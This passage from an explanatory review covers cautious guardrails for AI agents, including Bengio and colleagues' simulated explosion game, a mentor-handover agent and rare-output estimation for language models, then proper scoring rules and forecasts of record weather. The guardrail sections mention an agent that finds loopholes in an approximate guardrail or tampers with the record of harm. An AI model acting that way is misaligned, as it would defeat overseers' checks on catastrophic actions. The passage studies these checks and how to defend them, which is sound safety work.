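Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game. An agent has up to 25 turns, and on each turn it chooses one of ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that match a hidden list, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added on every turn. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. If the reward exceeds a threshold, set at the typical average reward of the best action, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent is therefore drawn towards the actions most likely to cause an explosion.

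Across 10,000 episodes for each setting, the results depended heavily on α. The guardrail rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail using the ordinary Bayesian prediction, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail built on the first bound was about as conservative as the one built on the second bound with a low α.

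For comparison, one guardrail was given the true theory. It almost eliminated deaths when its threshold for rejecting risky actions was low enough, but not when it allowed a 10% risk of death per turn. A constant 10% risk per turn gives a 93% chance of dying within 25 turns.

Each hidden list in this game has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the formal guarantee is informative only when α is below about 0.001. Averaged over all actions, the bound overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guarantees, but the overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate.

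The game is a favourable test, since one of the theories is always true and a computer can check all 1,024. Even under these conditions, caution has a real downside. The game can't test how the guardrail would do if every theory were wrong.

### When the truth isn't on the list

Both bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A coin is fair, but the only two theories with any prior weight are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The guardrail assigns almost all the probability to one theory, then to the other, and keeps switching forever.

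For independent data, they note that the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence can take the place of the true theory. The convergence result then still holds, but it protects poorly against catastrophes, because a small KL divergence still allows large underestimates of the probability of rare outcomes.

As long as harm is recorded correctly, no amount of data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm happens from one that predicts when harm is recorded, because both predict the same data. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before any data could have revealed the difference between the theories. This is an advantage over the ordinary prediction, which averages across theories and would give the tampering a low probability of harm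 if the first theory had little weight.

The remaining obstacles are practical. Nobody has an efficient way to compute the posterior over realistic theories of the world or to search it for the cautious theory. A neural network could approximate both steps, but the agent might learn to find loopholes in the approximation, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent that. This is the optimiser's problem from the previous section.

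### Later work

The 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor also uses a guardrail, but with a single estimate of the posterior. The guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted log-odds of harm from giving it are too far above those from staying silent. Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem concerns a predictor whose errors fit together into a harmful plan. It excludes harms from honest mistakes due to a lack of data, so it doesn't address the conflict described here. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the same kind of guardrail use a set of estimates and decide by the highest probability of harm among them. This brings back the caution of the 2024 bounds, and the guardrail could then approve an action, decline it or refer it to someone else.

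Ebtekar and Cohen avoid estimating the probability of harm from past data. The proof that their agent hands control to a mentor after a simple, unprecedented event doesn't depend on how much prior weight the true environment has. That weight matters for the cost instead. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps at which the agent hands over for safety is at most

L / (1 − γ) × log(1/w)

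where −L is the worst reward the agent considers possible, γ is its discount factor and w is the true environment's prior weight. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w at one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. This gives overcaution a ceiling, which the 2024 guardrail lacked. But the agent is only as safe as its mentors, and someone still has to establish that they would never cause the catastrophe themselves.

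## Scoring forecasts of rare events

Someone who can't measure the distance between the true distribution P and the predicted distribution Q can still score a model's forecasts as outcomes come in. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened. The rule is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. Each proper rule defines its own distance, the extra penalty a forecaster can expect for reporting Q when the truth is P, so two proper rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

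### The distance behind each score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with true probability p and forecast q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the distance is (p − q)². For the log score, the distance is KL(P||Q), the excess log loss. A less familiar rule gives a penalty of log q if the event doesn't happen and log q + 1/q if it does. Its expected penalty, log q + p/q, is lowest at q = p, and the excess over that minimum is the Itakura–Saito divergence:

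p/q − log(p/q) − 1

This depends only on the ratio of p to q. Suppose the true probability is one in a million, and two forecasts are each wrong by a factor of 1,000:

| Forecast | Brier | Log | Itakura–Saito |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (too low) | 10⁻¹² | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 992 |
| 10⁻³ (too high) | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 |

The Brier score penalizes the overestimate a million times more than the underestimate, and the log score penalizes it 168 times more. Itakura–Saito instead penalizes the underestimate 168 times more than the overestimate. A developer who chose between these forecasts by Brier or log score would pick the underestimate, which nearly rules out the catastrophe.

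The scores differ because they count different decisions. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) set out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, every smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no event has a distance of the form

∫ from p to q of (t − p) · ω(t) dt

for some weight function ω. One way to read t is as the price of a precaution, as a fraction of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking if the event's probability is above t. Someone who trusts the forecast q gets this wrong only when t lies between p and q, and the mistake costs |t − p|. The distance therefore adds up regret over many possible precautions, and ω(t) sets how much each price counts.

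For the Brier score, the weight ω(t) is the same for every ratio t of a precaution's cost to the loss, so precautions that cost less than a millionth of the loss barely affect the score. These are the precautions that the forecast of 10⁻⁹ gets wrong. For the log score, ω(t) is 1/(t(1 − t)). For Itakura–Saito, it is 1/t², which puts most of the weight on precautions that cost very little compared with the disaster.

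Itakura–Saito is hard to use with real outcomes. The forecast of 10⁻⁹ scores better than the true probability p every time the event doesn't happen, and gets a penalty of about a billion when it does. The dangerous forecast therefore scores better in any sample too small to contain the event, as it does under the Brier and log scores. The comparison is reliable only if the sample is far larger or someone already knows p.

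### Rare outputs of language models

For small language models, researchers can find p by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model ranks a particular rare token as the most likely next one when the input is random text of a given kind, such as hexadecimal characters or jumbled Spanish. They were concerned about AI systems that behave well in training but fail on inputs that are rare there and could become common after release or under attack.

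"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random text. To find the true probabilities, it ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. It then tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method about 65,000 runs, which is usually too few for random sampling to produce the token even once.

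Importance sampling draws inputs that make the target token more likely, then weights each input that produces the token by how much less likely that input was under the original distribution. One version adjusts each position in the text separately, and another takes a guided random walk through whole inputs. Either version gives an estimate of zero if it finds no input that produces the token.

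Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that produces the target token. Its main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's activations on 65,000 random inputs and splits each activation into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. QLD then pairs every component with every remainder, which gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

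These are the average Itakura–Saito losses:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it underestimated every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimated every one by a factor of 11.

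Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling depends on how well it can search for failures. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if we treat the output as random.

The losses in the table also depend on a correction. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and many estimates were. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens. An overseer worried about a real catastrophe wouldn't have true probabilities with which to fit the curve.

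### How the penalty changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu avoid this correction with a shifted-power loss, which uses the weight ω(t) = (t + ε)^(−α). It has three settings:

- α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates.
- ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is zero.
- γ is an optional premium for rarity. At γ = 0, only relative errors matter, and at γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

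With ε and γ at zero, the two forecasts from the earlier example get these penalties:

| α | Forecast 10⁻⁹ (too low) | Forecast 10⁻³ (too high) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.5 | 499,000 |
| 1 (close to the log score) | 5.9 | 992 |
| 1.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 992 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 499,000 | 0.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and between 3 and 6 for catastrophic-risk audits. The high settings are a poor way to rank methods that are all somewhat wrong. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for underestimating by a factor of 2. A method that called every event certain would therefore do as well as one that underestimated every probability by a factor of 2. The rule is still proper, since the true probability gets the best expected score.

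A newly proposed estimator uses splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and measures how close each comes to producing the target token. It keeps roughly the closest 40% and copies them to restore the original number. It then moves the copies at random, without letting them fall below the level already reached, and repeats these steps until the activations produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. About 23 rounds are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

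On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the average losses were:

| | Splitting, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

The ranking flips because QLD tends to overestimate, which incurs little penalty at α = 2, while the splitting method is less biased but sometimes severely underestimates. QLD also beat both kinds of importance sampling, the reverse of Wu and Hilton's result. Parulekar and Liu left out the calibration that had hidden the zero estimates, and they fixed a bug in QLD.

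The splitting method's lead at α = 1.5 is fragile. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce the token only about four times, so the estimate used as the true value has a standard error of 48%. When the researchers removed the least reliable targets, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently. It also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

The method's accuracy depends heavily on the tail of the distribution it fits to the activations. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets, it underestimated the probabilities of 11 by a factor of at least 1,000 when it used a normal distribution, but of only one when it used the heavier tail from the main experiments.

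In all of these experiments, p is the frequency of a model's own output under an input distribution that the researchers specified and could sample as often as they liked. Similar methods might help compute a world model's nominal probability q for a catastrophe too rare to appear in its simulated runs, but they would give no information about the true probability p, because nobody can sample reality in this way.

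### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasts only after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if forecasts are judged only on the cases where disaster struck, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

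They demonstrate this with simulated outcomes that are partly predictable. An informed forecaster knows the predictable part, an uninformed one knows only the overall distribution, and an "extremist" has the same knowledge as the informed one but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The scores are continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), which add up the Brier scores for "the outcome is at most z" over all values of z:

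| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All cases, threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Lower scores are better, so the extremist gets the best score if we score only the cases with extreme outcomes. The threshold-weighted score in the last column fixes this by keeping every case but adding up the Brier scores only for values of z above a high threshold.

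*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the threshold-weighted score with a heat forecast. The local record is 40 °C, and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the penalty is about 1.4. If it stays below 40 °C, the forecast was a false alarm and the penalty is about 0.6. A forecast that ruled out a record would get a penalty of 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. Because the score penalizes false alarms, forecasters can no longer win by always predicting a record.

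The same problem affects economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with parameters and volatility that changed over time was best over all quarters, but a simpler model with fixed parameters looked better in the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth. For inflation, scoring only the extreme quarters made all four models seem more accurate a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe. Threshold-weighted scores mostly restored the original ranking. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) provides a similar remedy for single-number forecasts.

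If no outcome in the sample passes the threshold, threshold-weighted scores give the best score to the forecast with the least probability above it, whether or not that forecast is right. Lerch and colleagues simulated samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favoured a normal forecast over a better one that mixed the normal distribution with the true one.

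### Tails that no expected score can identify

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a better score would not solve this problem, even with unlimited data. For any proper score with finite expected values, a forecast can have a much heavier tail than the truth and still get an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof mixes a small fraction λ of a heavy-tailed distribution F into the true distribution G. As λ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches G's, but for any λ above zero, F dominates the mixture far enough out in the tail.

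A similar argument covers the more dangerous case, in which the forecast's tail is too light. Suppose outcomes normally follow G, but with probability λ they come from a catastrophic distribution F. The forecaster knows only about G. Write S(A, B) for the expected penalty of forecasting A when the truth is B. The extra penalty for leaving out the catastrophe is then at most

λ × ( S(G, F) − S(F, F) )

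This holds because the true mixture can't score better than F when outcomes follow F, or better than G when they follow G. If λ is one in a million, the difference in score is at most a millionth of what it would be if every outcome were catastrophic. This bound doesn't limit the log score if G rules out something that F allows, because S(G, F) is then infinite.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a whole class of proper scores doesn't avoid the problem either.

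The result is less of a problem for some quantities used in finance. Banks often report value at risk, a high quantile of their losses, and some scores have their best expected value when the reported quantile is correct. No such score exists for the conditional value at risk (CVaR) alone, but one does for CVaR and the quantile together. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that a risk manager may need these quantities more than the tail index, which is often a step towards estimating them. Even so, a suitable score can vary so much between samples that a realistic amount of data isn't enough.

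### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. This can be true overall and false for extremes, so they define tail calibration by two conditions on outcomes above a threshold t, as t rises:

- **Occurrence:** the true probability of an outcome above t, divided by the average probability the forecasts gave it, approaches 1.
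- **Severity:** when an outcome does exceed t, the size of the excess matches the forecasts. For example, about half of the excesses should be above the median that the forecasts gave for them.

A forecast must get both the frequency and the severity of extreme outcomes right. Suppose it gives every extreme outcome a thousandth of its true probability. The severity is still right, because the relative chances of large and very large outcomes haven't changed, but extremes happen 1,000 times as often as predicted.

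Forecasts can also fail in the opposite way, by being right about how often storms exceed any threshold but badly underestimating the worst storms. Suppose each day has its own typical storm size, and a forecaster announces a typical size drawn independently from the same distribution. The announced sizes match the true ones overall, so the frequencies are right. But the worst storms come on days when the typical size is large, and on those days the forecaster usually announces a smaller one.

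For a single fixed forecast, the occurrence ratio is p/q for the event "the outcome exceeds t". Like max-divergence, tail calibration therefore concerns ratios, but only for threshold events and only in the limit. When forecasts vary from day to day, the unconditional version can also miss errors that cancel out, as in the ferry example. Checking tail calibration requires enough outcomes above the threshold, so we can't use it to certify a forecast about a catastrophe that has never happened.

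### AI forecasts of record weather

Temperatures break local records in many places every year, and researchers can now check AI models' probabilistic forecasts against these rare events. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They compared the models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions, and with a statistically corrected version of that ensemble. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

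| Forecast | Brier improvement for records | Observed records / forecast records | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers a range of lead times. Records happened 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted, while both AI models were close to calibrated. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but partly because it predicted about 39% more records than occurred. Counting only missed records would not have revealed the false alarms.

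These results seem to contradict a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, found that AI models underestimated how often temperatures broke records and by how much. Those models gave a single forecast instead of a distribution. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst of them. If we look only at cases where a record was broken, even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low. The earlier results are therefore weak evidence that AI models can't handle unprecedented weather.

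Van Velthoven and colleagues used the threshold-weighted and Brier scores to compare four AI ensembles with the physics-based one at lead times of two to ten days. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps scaled to how much each place's extremes normally vary. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and threshold, and their advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times.

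This is good evidence that AI forecasts can stay useful beyond local records, but a model's training data may include greater heat elsewhere. The two studies also used different reconstructions of the weather as the truth. In Wessel and colleagues' data, the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, but Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. When they re-examined single-valued forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of the models.
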